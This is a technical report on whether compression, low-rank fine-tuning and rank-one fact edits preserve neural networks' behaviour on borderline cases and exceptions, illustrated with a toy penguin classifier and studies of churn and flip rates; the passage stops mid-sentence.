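# Whether small parameter edits preserve the edge-case behaviour of learned concepts

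## What counts as a small edit and an edge case

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses to compute an answer from an input. Training sets the weights, but developers often change them afterwards to compress a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware, fine-tune it for a new job, or correct a single wrong fact. They usually check such an edit by measuring average accuracy on a test set, which can miss a lot of what changed. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had about the same average accuracy but disagreed on a narrow subset of the pictures.

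### A robin, a duck and a penguin

In this report, a concept is a category or rule that a model applies across many inputs. It shows in the model's answers, and no single weight contains it. An exception is a case that the rule seems to cover but doesn't. For the concept "birds fly", a robin is a typical case and a penguin is an exception, because it is a bird that doesn't fly. Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics, because they state a generalization without a word like "all" or "most". *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generated 6,297 exceptions for about 650 generics, or nearly ten per rule, so a concept usually has many exceptions to get right. Exceptions can also be common. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example "mosquitoes carry malaria", which people accept although only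 a few mosquitoes carry it.

Some birds fall between robins and penguins in their ability to fly. Heers, Coultley and Gregorio (2026), in *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards, Indian Runner Ducks*, crossed mallards with Indian Runner ducks, a domestic breed that does not fly. The hybrids varied, but on average they performed between the two parent groups in vertical take-off, and some flew up onto raised surfaces where the Runners usually walked. The question "Does this duck fly?" has no clear answer for such a bird. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes borderline cases like this as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts. The competing verdicts can come from the same person. According to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*, people who judged more than once whether an olive is a fruit, or a sponge a kitchen utensil, changed their minds about borderline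 items up to 22 percent of the time.

The penguin is a clear case, not a more extreme version of the doubtful duck. Hampton (2007) points out in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that robins and penguins are both indisputably birds, even though robins are more typical. It is also clear that penguins don't fly.

For a model, the distinction has to rest on the model's own answers. An edge case is either a borderline case, where the model's two leading answers are nearly tied, or an exception, where the general rule gives the wrong answer, regardless of the model's confidence. The two can overlap, since a weak model's leading answers about penguins may be nearly tied. A case that people find hard may not be hard for the model. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared human ratings of typicality with the similarity between a model's internal vectors for an item and its category,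 such as "robin" and "bird". At the input layer, the correlation was below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind current chatbots. A list of cases that people find atypical is therefore a poor substitute for the model's scores.

Borderline cases and exceptions can also fail for different reasons. Almost any disturbance can change the answer on a borderline case. A confident answer that penguins can't fly will survive a slight disturbance, but it depends on something that overrides the general rule that birds fly. If an edit damages that override, the model may answer with equal confidence that penguins fly.

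Language models make mistakes about exceptions even before they are edited. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. One pattern, the "Penguin Principle", concludes that Tweety doesn't fly from the premises that birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin. Several of the strongest models did well on many patterns, but most models either confused conclusions that allow exceptions with strict deductions or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". A wrong answer about penguins after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the error, unless the unedited base model answered correctly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran their open-weight models in compressed form, most at 6 bits per weight and three of the larger ones at 3, so their scores for those models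 are already scores for edited copies.

### A model with four weights

A classifier's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. With only two answers and a margin m, the leading answer has probability eᵐ/(1 + eᵐ), so a margin of zero means 50 percent and a margin of 2.6 means about 93 percent. The margin does not capture every kind of doubt. Égré also mentions inputs that fit no existing category, so that even the most probable answer has a very low probability.

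A toy model receives two numbers about an animal, one for how strongly it registers as a bird and one for how strongly it registers as staying on the ground. A 2 by 2 matrix W, with rows (2.9, 0) and (0, 1.1), turns these into two logits. The logit for "flies" is 2.9 times the first number, and the logit for "does not fly" is 1.1 times the second. The table gives the leading answer and its margin with the original weights and after two different edits.

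| Input | Original weights | Weights rounded to 3 and 1 | The 1.1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (1, 0) | flies, by 2.9 | flies, by 3.0 | flies, by 2.9 |
| Hybrid duck (1, 2.7) | does not fly, by 0.07 | flies, by 0.3 | flies, by 2.9 |
| Penguin (1, 5) | does not fly, by 2.6 | does not fly, by 2.0 | flies, by 2.9 |

Rounding the weights changes the model's answer for the duck but not for the penguin. Setting the smaller weight to zero makes the model confidently classify the penguin as able to fly. Neither edit changes the answer for the robin, which is the bird a casual test would try first.

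The update, written ΔW, is the difference between the edited weights and the original ones. Its two most important properties are its norm and its rank. The norm measures the update's overall size. Here it means the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the update acts. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one because its output is always a multiple of (1, 2).

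The singular value decomposition, or SVD, makes this precise for any matrix. It splits the matrix into components, each of which takes one input direction, scales it by a factor called the singular value, and maps it to one output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank is the number of components with a nonzero singular value. The toy matrix's components are simply its two columns, with singular values 2.9 and 1.1, so its rank is two.

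Keeping the k strongest components of a matrix and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank k or less. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses this classical theorem to choose ranks. It defines the cumulative energy E(k) as the sum of the k largest squared singular values divided by the sum of all of them, so the relative error of the approximation is √(1 − E(k)). In the toy matrix, E(1) is 8.41/9.62, or 0.87, and the error is about 35 percent. This error measures closeness in the entries of the matrix and doesn't account for which inputs the model will meet. The last column of the table is the best rank-one approximation, and it gets the penguin wrong. The toy numbers were chosen to produce this result, so they can't show whether trained networks keep their exceptions in weak components, as some theory suggests.

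### Three families of edit

The first family of edits compresses the whole model. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes parts of the network outright. The simplest form deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values until a chosen share is gone, which is how the 1.1 was removed. Hooker and colleagues pruned between 30 and 90 percent of the weights, but they did so gradually during training, so the surviving weights could adjust. They also trained 30 new networks for each pruning level, so there is no single base model to subtract from a pruned one. Their experiment therefore compares populations of networks, which is slightly different from editing a finished network.

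Quantization keeps the weights but stores them at lower precision. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so a simple 8-bit scheme spaces 256 levels evenly over the range of the weights and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, and no weight moves by more than about 0.004. Hooker and colleagues quantized only after training, at 16 bits and in two 8-bit versions, so their quantized models can be compared directly with the base model.

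The second family trains a low-rank update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common method, low-rank adaptation. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the original matrix W, which has d rows and k columns.
2. Add a tall matrix B with d rows and r columns, and a wide matrix A with r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The layer now computes Wx + BAx for an input x, with the second term scaled by a constant.
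3. Start A at random values and B at zero, so that the model initially behaves exactly as before, and train only A and B.
4. Either store the two matrices apart from the model, as an adapter, or add their product into W, after which the model runs at its old speed. Subtracting the product restores the base model.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the two added matrices have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4 percent as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same rank and gives 4,096 as an example of the width. The share can be smaller across a whole model because developers don't have to adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues put it as low as 0.01 percent for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights.

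The minimum rank that works depends on the task. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288. Kim and colleagues needed ranks of about 128 to match full fine-tuning in a model that controls robots, compared with 4 to 8 in a language model. Both findings are based on overall task performance, so they don't show whether a rank that preserves average performance is also high enough for edge cases.

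The third family rewrites one association at a chosen layer. Suppose a developer wants to change what the model answers about robins. She picks a layer and records the vector k with which the network represents "robin" as it enters that layer's matrix. She then works out an output v that would lead the model to the new answer, and adds the smallest update that sends k to v:

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

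This update has rank one. It shifts the output for each input in proportion to that input's overlap with k, so only inputs perpendicular to k are unaffected. Practical methods adjust the formula to protect other stored associations. The scope of an edit is the set of inputs whose answers ought to change because of it, and the formula does not specify which inputs those are. In the toy model, "robin" and the generic "bird" are both the vector (1, 0), so swapping the robin's two scores to make it flightless also makes every other bird flightless.

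### Four meanings of "small"

Calling an edit small can mean that training adjusted few numbers, that ΔW has low rank, that ΔW has a small norm, or that the result takes few bits to store. People switch between these meanings, but an edit can be small in one sense and large in another. A rank-8 adapter has only 65,536 trained numbers, but their product generally changes all 16,777,216 entries of the matrix, and the method doesn't limit the norm of the change. Quantization in its simplest form trains nothing, but it shifts nearly every weight slightly, and ΔW usually has full rank.

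Rank and norm can order edits by size very differently. In the toy model, rounding the two weights is the largest of three edits by rank but the smallest by norm. The rounding update has full rank, but its norm is under 5 percent of W's. Deleting the 1.1 changes one weight and has rank one, with a norm 35 percent of W's. The edit that grounds the robin also has rank one, but its norm is 132 percent of W's.

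The number of bits measures the size of the file, not the change in behaviour. At 16 bits per number, the large matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and its rank-8 adapter about 0.13 megabytes. Eight-bit quantization halves the size of the matrix. The adapter can still carry an update with a large norm despite its small file size.

### Old edges and new ones

There are two questions to ask about any of these edits. The first is whether it preserves the edge-case behaviour of existing concepts. If a model correctly answered that penguins can't fly before a company compressed it, it should still do so afterwards, and researchers can check by counting how many answers change. The second, for edits meant to teach or change a concept, is whether such a small update can also carry that concept's own edge cases. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the fact that Indian Runner ducks don't fly would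 want it to stay cautious about hybrids and still answer that mallards can fly.

Compression raises only the question of whether old edge-case behaviour survives, because it is not supposed to teach the model anything. A low-rank update or a rewritten association also raises the question of whether the model has learned what the edit was meant to teach, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. LoRA before its first training step is the extreme case. Its matrix B is zero, so the model handles every old edge case as before but has learned nothing new.

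## What theory predicts about which cases are lost

Borderline cases and confident exceptions fail for different reasons, so they need different theory. An argument about margins covers borderline cases, which can be lost when an edit moves all of a model's scores a little. A theorem about low-rank approximation helps explain how confident exceptions can be lost when an edit removes what one particular answer depends on.

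### Near-ties flip first

If an edit moves no logit by more than δ, the leading logit can fall by at most δ and any other can rise by at most δ, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2δ. Only cases with a margin below 2δ before the edit can change class. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses the same step in a proof about test error, where moving every output of a network by less than γ/4 changes the gap between any two outputs by less than γ/2.

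The four-weight bird model follows this rule. Rounding its weights moves the penguin's two logits by 0.1 and 0.5. The larger change gives δ = 0.5, so any margin above 2δ = 1 is safe, and the penguin's is 2.6. The hybrid duck's logits move by 0.1 and 0.27, which puts margins below 0.54 at risk. The duck's margin is 0.07, and its classification flips.

The number of cases that flip depends on how many are close to a tie. Suppose a model's margins have a density of 0.3 per unit near zero, so that 3 percent of all cases have a margin below 0.1. An edit shifts every margin by 0.1, up or down with equal chance. Cases with a margin above 0.1 can't reach zero. Of the 3 percent below 0.1, half move away from the tie and half cross it, so 1.5 percent of all cases flip. If the shifts vary in size, their mean size replaces the 0.1, provided that the density stays flat over the range. *How Divergence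 Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the same result, half the density times the mean size of the shift.

Flips of this kind barely change average accuracy. If there are only two possible answers and the model was right on 55 percent of its near-ties, flipping near-ties that make up 1.5 percent of all cases turns about 0.8 percent of cases from right to wrong and 0.7 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 0.15 percentage points, a tenth of the share of answers that changed.

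To use the argument before running the edited model, a developer needs a value for δ, and the weights alone give only a crude one. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a limit for networks built from plain layers with the ReLU function between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The limit uses each layer's spectral norm, its largest singular value, which is the most by which the layer can stretch any input. For a network with d layers, the output moves by at most

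e × (length of the input) × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (sum of the layers' relative changes)

where e is about 2.72 and a layer's relative change is the spectral norm of its update divided by its own. The result holds only if no layer's relative change exceeds 1/d.

If each of 12 layers has a spectral norm of 1 and is changed by 1 percent, the output for an input of length 1 moves by at most 0.33, which would protect most confident answers. If each layer has a spectral norm of 2 instead, the product of the norms is 4,096 and the limit rises to over 1,300, too large to protect any answer. The actual movement may still be tiny, because the limit describes the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the disturbance as much as it can. Developers will usually learn more about δ by running the original and edited models on the same inputs.

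Measuring δ only on typical cases can make confidently stored exceptions look safer than they are. The margin argument protects a penguin only if δ is small for penguins. Setting the toy model's 1.1 to zero leaves both of the robin's logits unchanged, so an estimate of δ from robins would be zero, but the same edit lowers the penguin's "does not fly" logit by 5.5. With the true δ of 5.5, the argument protects only margins above 11, and no case in the toy model has a margin that large.

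The argument is useful for borderline cases because they can be identified before the edit by their small margins. A confident exception flips only if the edit moves its logits much further than usual. A margin of 2.6 could depend on a thousand weights or just one, and its size doesn't indicate which.

### What truncation drops

Theory is most specific about what is lost in truncation, an edit that keeps only a matrix's strongest singular directions. By the Eckart-Young theorem, truncation gives the smallest total squared error possible at its rank, equal to the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

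If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, with mean square 1 along each, the total squared error (the squared Frobenius norm of the dropped part) equals the mean squared error of the outputs. The theorem therefore guarantees the lowest average error over such inputs, but it guarantees little about the worst relative loss on any one of them.

An update can have one component with a singular value of 10 that carries a new rule, and another with a singular value of 1 that carries an exception to it. In the simplest case, typical inputs lie wholly along the first direction and exceptions wholly along the second. Cutting the update to rank one removes the second component but keeps 100/101, or 99 percent, of the update's squared size. The relative error is just under 0.1. This meets the 99 percent target that Kim and colleagues give as an example of a sensible tolerance, but the exception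 loses its whole correction. If the base model preferred the wrong answer by 0.6 and the correction gave the right answer a lead of 0.4, the trimmed model again prefers the wrong answer by 0.6.

If 1 percent of inputs are exceptions, accuracy on them can fall from 100 percent to zero while overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. Kim and colleagues define the rank a task needs as the smallest rank that brings the loss within a chosen tolerance of the target, and a model can meet a modest tolerance even if it gets every exception in the data wrong.

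A component with a small singular value can still support a very confident answer if the few inputs that use it have large values along its direction. Dropping a singular value of 1 changes the output by at most 1 for an input of length 1, but some inputs have larger values along that direction. In the toy matrix, the weaker component has a singular value of only 1.1, but the penguin has a value of 5 for staying on the ground, so the component contributes 5.5 to the penguin's logit.

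Truncation can also preserve the exceptions. Suppose the base model handles typical birds well but gets penguins badly wrong. Fine-tuning then has to make a correction of 10 for penguins and perhaps an adjustment of 1 for everything else. Truncating the weight change to rank one keeps the full correction for penguins and drops the small adjustment. The model still gets typical birds right because they had large margins before fine-tuning. Truncation removes first whatever needed the smallest change to the weights, which is not always the exceptions.

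A developer could try to improve on this by weighting each direction by how often inputs use it. If exceptions are 1 percent of inputs, this makes the original example worse, because the rule's weighted share is 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the exception's is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. In the reversed example the two shares are almost equal, at 1.00 for the exception and 0.99 for the adjustment. If exceptions were half a percent of inputs, the method would drop their correction even though it is ten times as strong as the adjustment.

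Real updates seldom split as neatly as 10 and 1. In *Delta-SVD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) truncated the updates of image generators fine-tuned to draw one particular subject. On average, 19 percent of the singular directions held 90 percent of an update's squared size. When they cut the updates to a mean rank of one per layer, the images still showed the right kind of object with roughly the right appearance, but a score for likeness to the actual subject fell from 0.707 to 0.577. This fits the idea that general features survive truncation better than particular ones, although a subject's details are not exceptions to a rule. In the robot models that Kim and colleagues studied, reaching 99 percent took 20 to 90 percent of the full rank, depending on the part of the network and the data, so a cut to rank one would discard far more than exceptions.

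### The room that exceptions take up

Truncation starts from a rule and an exception that the weights already hold. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask how much room a learner needs to hold both in the first place. Their model is simple enough to solve with mathematics:

1. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden "teacher", which is also a list of d random numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sign of the sum is the rule's label, +1 or −1.
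2. Most of the training examples carry the rule's label. A share ε of them, the "facts", carry the result of a coin toss instead.
3. The learner trains on n examples without knowing which are facts.
4. It then faces two tests. On new inputs, the right answer is the rule's. On the facts from training, the right answer is whatever the coin toss gave.

Half of the coin-toss labels agree with the rule by chance, so only a share ε/2 of the examples are exceptions to it. A learner that knew the rule perfectly and memorized nothing would get half of the facts wrong. During training, the facts are indistinguishable from labelling errors, and they are worth memorizing only because of the second test.

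The simplest learner has one weight for each of the d input numbers. It can fit every training label, including the facts, if there are not too many examples per weight. The limit depends on the training method. With the hinge loss, a standard choice, and almost no penalty on large weights, the limit is two examples per weight when every label is a coin toss. Labels that follow a rule are easier to fit, so the limit is higher when the data include them. Solving the equation that Farné and colleagues give for such mixed data gives a limit of about 3.8 when 10 percent of the labels are facts and about 8.5 when 1 percent are.

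Even when this learner fits everything, it does not do well on both tests, because the same few weights must align with the teacher and also adjust to fit each fact. A stronger penalty on large weights always worsens recall of the facts, though up to a point it improves performance on the rule. No penalty strength gives reasonably low error on both.

Extra capacity eases the conflict. Farné and colleagues next pass each input through p fixed random functions and train one weight for each function. Perfect recall becomes possible once p is large enough relative to d. With infinitely many functions it is always possible, provided they are not purely linear. The remaining question is how much perfect recall harms learning of the rule.

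That price depends on two numbers. One, μ₁, measures how strongly the functions respond to the input in a straight line, and this part serves the rule. The other, μ⋆, measures everything else in the response, and this part can store individual points. For training with squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the ideal balance:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 10 percent facts, the ideal ratio is about 1.03, so the two parts should be almost equally strong. With 50 percent facts, it is about 0.44. The paper's main result is that, at the ideal ratio, a learner with practically no penalty on its weights recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as any learner of this kind can. If μ₁ is too strong, the learner can learn the rule that well only with a penalty that makes it forget some facts. If μ⋆ is too strong, it remembers the facts but learns the rule less well. With the hinge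 loss, the best setting for the rule and perfect recall don't quite coincide.

The learners in this analysis also learn slowly. With squared error and any fixed share of facts, quadrupling the data only halves their error on new inputs, whereas the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still memorize the facts.

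They don't edit a finished model, so applying their result to compression means assuming that compression restricts a trained model in much the same way that a penalty on large weights or a limit on the number of functions restricts a learner during training. If so, compression can make a model lose exceptions it had learned while its accuracy on new, rule-following inputs stays level or even rises. A developer who measured only that accuracy would mistake the edit for an improvement.

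An experiment with real images shows that the conflict can be avoided. Farné and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on a set of 6,144 pictures, 1,228 of which were cars with random labels. They then froze each network's internal features and refitted its last layer with penalties of different strengths. At the penalty strength that worked best on new cats and dogs, a two-layer network no longer reproduced some of the car labels, while a four-layer network with a matched number of parameters still reproduced all of them. Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone explains the difference, and they do not explain how training produces features that avoid the conflict.

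### Why learners memorize rare cases

A random label on a car is harder to store than the fact that penguins can't fly, because nothing else in the data supports the label. Most exceptions fall between these two cases, since they belong to small groups whose members resemble one another. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) works out what a learner should do when a group is so rare that the training data contain only one member.

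He treats each class as a mixture of many groups. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background. A few groups are common, and a long tail of others are rare. Suppose a group appears once among n training examples. It may make up about 1/n of all the data, in which case memorizing its label will help the learner classify future members. Or it may be an outlier that will almost never appear again. The learner can't tell which from one example, so the best policy is to memorize the label in both cases.

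Memorization here means that, across many training runs, models trained with a given example label it correctly much more often than models trained without it. Feldman suggests a threshold such as 0.5 for the difference between the two rates. A large difference means that the rest of the data would not have led the models to that label.

Feldman then proves that the expected error is at least

(lowest possible error) + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

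where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. He gives a numerical case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then one-offs, which makes 8,500 of them. Each one that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. A learner that fits them badly ends up about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15 percent error with ten equally common classes.

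The inequality holds for every learning procedure, including training a network and then compressing it. If the model lost 1,000 of the 8,500 one-offs through compression and was otherwise unchanged, its error would rise by 0.94 percentage points. That is more than a tenth of the rarest cases, yet many developers would accept that drop in average accuracy in exchange for a smaller model.

Feldman lists compression as one of the techniques that limit memorization, and he offers his argument as an explanation for experiments in which accuracy fell more for rarer groups. His informal account of the mechanism is that fitting a label the other examples don't predict takes extra capacity, so a learner that has to save capacity will leave it unfitted. The theorem gives how much error increases when one-offs are lost, but it doesn't show that any particular pruning or quantization method will lose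 them.

Some of what a model memorizes is wrong, and an edit that erased only mislabelled examples would do no harm. But the model's own scores may not be enough to separate mislabelled examples from rare, correctly labelled ones. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, built image datasets in which 20 percent of the examples were atypical and another 20 percent had shuffled labels. After ordinary training, the network assigned low probabilities in the same range to the atypical images' correct labels and the mislabelled images' false labels. The two groups became easier to distinguish when the researchers added altered copies of the images during training, especially when they did so only for images on which the network was unsure. The low probabilities also suggest that many rare cases are borderline. If so, even a slight general shift in the model could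 change how it classifies them.

It is less certain how much of the tail matters in practice. Feldman reports that in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorized examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy, and that they found many pairs of similar, unusual images where the model's answer on one depended on having trained on the other. But the review *SoK* (2023) notes that not every memorized example from the tail has a significant effect on any test case. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of them. Forgetting one could then damage answers well outside its own group,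 making losses worse than Feldman's count.

### Where real networks may depart from the theory

Several of these arguments hold only if different cases use separate directions. Singular directions are perpendicular by construction, but concepts don't have to line up with them. Feldman assumes near-perpendicular groups when he extends his result to linear classifiers, and he notes that his condition can be met only if inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. In his worked example, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of training examples.

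An exception that has to override a rule on similar inputs can't be as weak as the 1 in the earlier truncation example. Suppose that a penguin's input vector overlaps with the typical bird's by 0.6. A correction of 10 for the rule then reaches the penguin with a strength of 6, so the penguin's own correction must be above 6 to override it. If that correction is 7, the exception wins by 1, and the full update has singular values of about 11.1 and 5.0. The larger component holds only 83 percent of the update's squared size, so a developer with a 99 percent target would keep both components, and the exception would survive. Truncating to rank one would still lose the exception, with the rule winning on the penguin by 3.3.

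The margin argument is useful in practice only when shifts are small, and it reliably predicts the number of flips only when the shifts are also spread evenly across directions. Heavy pruning can make them large. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a limit that applies to a 32-layer network only if no layer changes by more than about 3 percent of its spectral norm, and that doesn't cover the attention layers in current language models. An edit that pulled every margin 0.1 towards zero would flip all of the 3 percent of cases near the boundary in the earlier example, twice as many as an edit that shifted margins in random directions.

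Halving an edit does not necessarily halve the damage. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) attributes to Wu and colleagues the proposal that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, and tests it on a small decision model, but individual parts of a network need not behave that way. Suppose the model's override for penguins comes from one unit with the output 20 × max(0, 5w − 4.9), where w is a weight equal to 1. The unit adds 2 to the "does not fly" logit. Reducing w by 1 percent halves that contribution, and reducing it by 2 percent removes it, after which further reductions make no difference. A network that stored its exceptions this way could lose confident answers after an edit far too small to change a linear model's answers.

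## How loss at the edges is measured

An edit that breaks some answers and fixes about as many others leaves average accuracy about the same. Singh (2026) gives an example in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, using two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. One copy was made with the quantization method GPTQ and the other with AWQ. Both answered the same 1,000 school maths problems in five runs, each with different sample text to guide the rounding of the weights. On average, the GPTQ copy got 74.28 percent right and the AWQ copy 73.70 percent. The table shows the number of problems with each outcome, rounded to whole numbers.

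| GPTQ copy | AWQ copy | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 652 |
| Right | Wrong | 91 |
| Wrong | Right | 85 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 62 |

The gap in accuracy is the difference between the 91 losses and the 85 gains. Churn is their sum:

churn = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / all items

Here it is 17.7 percent, about 30 times the gap in accuracy. A decision flip is any change in the leading answer, so the flip rate also includes the 110 problems on which the copies gave different wrong answers:

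flip rate = items whose leading answer changed / all items

The result is 28.7 percent. Both copies are compressed, so these figures compare two edits of one model, but the same formulas can also compare an edited model with its base model.

Counting flips doesn't require an answer key, so it is the only usable count for cases like the hybrid duck, where no answer is clearly right. For exceptions, it is better to report losses and gains separately, because churn counts a newly wrong answer about penguins the same as a newly corrected one. Developers who shrink an update after training also need to know the retained gain, which is the share of the update's benefit that remains.

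Even a mild edit flips some answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to 16-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The copies scored 49.6 and 49.5 percent but disagreed on 5.0 percent of the questions.

Scoring rules can create apparent changes that have nothing to do with concepts. One scoring program rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. When Singh switched to a more lenient rule, the measured accuracy of an uncompressed model rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same output. An edit that only changed how a model writes its answers could therefore look like heavy churn under a strict rule.

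### Two measures of how far the probabilities moved

Counting flips ignores how far an answer moved. Two common measures compare the full set of probabilities instead. If the base model gives answer v the probability p(v) and the edited model gives it q(v), then

total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

where Σ means the sum over all possible answers. Total variation is the amount of probability that moved from some answers to others, so it runs from 0 to 1. KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the base model's own probabilities. It has no upper limit, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Researchers usually report the average of either measure over a whole test text.

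The four-weight bird model from earlier shows how the measures differ on single cases.

| Case and edit | Answer changes? | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, weights rounded | no | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Hybrid duck, weights rounded | yes | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| Penguin, weights rounded | no | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Penguin, the 1.1 set to zero | yes | 0.88 | 2.5 |

Rounding changes the predictions for the duck and the penguin by similar amounts in KL divergence, but only the duck's answer flips. Averaging over cases can obscure even larger changes. If 99 percent of cases are robins and 1 percent are penguins, setting the 1.1 to zero makes the model predict that every penguin flies, yet the average total variation is only 0.009 because the predictions for robins don't change. The total variation for the duck under rounding is more than ten times as large.

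### Why flips follow the square root of KL

For small edits, the share of flipped answers grows in proportion to total variation and to the square root of KL divergence. The reason is easiest to see with two possible answers. Let a be the probability of the leading answer, and suppose an edit shifts the margin by a small amount s.

1. The probability of the leading answer changes by about a(1 − a)s, and with two answers this is the total variation. At a near-tie, where a is 0.5, a shift of 0.1 gives 0.025 and a shift of 0.2 gives 0.05.
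2. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and it can't be negative. The unedited model therefore sits at the bottom of a curve, where the slope is zero, and KL grows with the square of the shift. It is about a(1 − a)s²/2, so the same two shifts give 0.00125 and 0.005.
3. The share of flips is half the density of margins near zero times the mean shift, as the earlier argument about near-ties showed. With a density of 0.3, the two shifts flip 1.5 and 3 percent of cases.
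4. Doubling the shift has doubled the flips and quadrupled the KL divergence. Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL.

The same algebra explains why flips and total variation can be nearly equal. The factor a(1 − a) is the slope of the curve that turns margins into probabilities. That curve rises from one half at a tie to 1 at certainty, so its slopes add up to one half over all margins. If cases are spread evenly over the relevant margins, the average total variation and the share of flips both equal half the density of cases times the mean shift.

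### Tests on 802 altered copies

Beatriz Felicio tested both relations in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Of the nine kinds of alteration, three rounded the weights, three pruned them, one rounded the model's stored working data on earlier text, one removed whole layers, and one added random noise to the weights. The tests used five bodies of text, including maths problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles.

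A "decision" in this study is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. At each position, Felicio gave the base model and the altered copy the same preceding text and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the next token. Otherwise, one early flip could lead the models to produce different texts, and later positions would no longer be comparable.

The median was 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, and 95 percent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4 percent of next-token choices changed. The relation required no fitted constant. Total variation also predicted the flip rate, with a mean error of 3.6 percent, for 20 pairs of different models in which one, usually the smaller, drafted text for the other.

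In real models, cases are not spread evenly over the margins but become rarer as the margin grows, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Real models also choose among thousands of tokens, and those outside the leading pair gain and lose probability too, which lowers that number. Felicio found that the two effects roughly cancel.

When the model and text stayed the same, KL divergence closely followed the expected square-root relation, and all nine kinds of alteration lay within 5.5 percent of a shared curve on average. The relation deviated from a square root above about 0.25 nats. It failed completely for weights rounded to 2 bits, where 94 to 100 percent of decisions flipped.

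However, the factor that converts the square root of KL divergence into the share of decisions that changed ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts. A KL divergence of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, could therefore mean that between 1.3 and 5.7 percent of decisions changed.

Most of this fourfold range comes from averaging. Suppose one edit gives every token a KL divergence of 0.01, while another gives a quarter of the tokens 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both average 0.01, but the square root of the divergence averages 0.1 for the first edit and 0.05 for the second, where it is 0.2 on a quarter of the tokens and zero on the rest. If the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to this square root, the second edit causes half as many flips. On the maths problems, the model was nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, so a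 given average KL meant fewer flips than on ordinary text.

The choice between KL divergence and total variation matters when comparing compressed models from different reports. Felicio examined pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent. Across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8 percent of pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1.3 percent. Within one model and text, it had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2 percent.

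Computer code was the hardest test. Felicio fixed five predictions in advance and then checked them on Python programs written by eight of the 19 models. The two that held for all eight were the near-square-root growth and the ratio of flips to total variation, which stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. The three other predictions all concerned KL:

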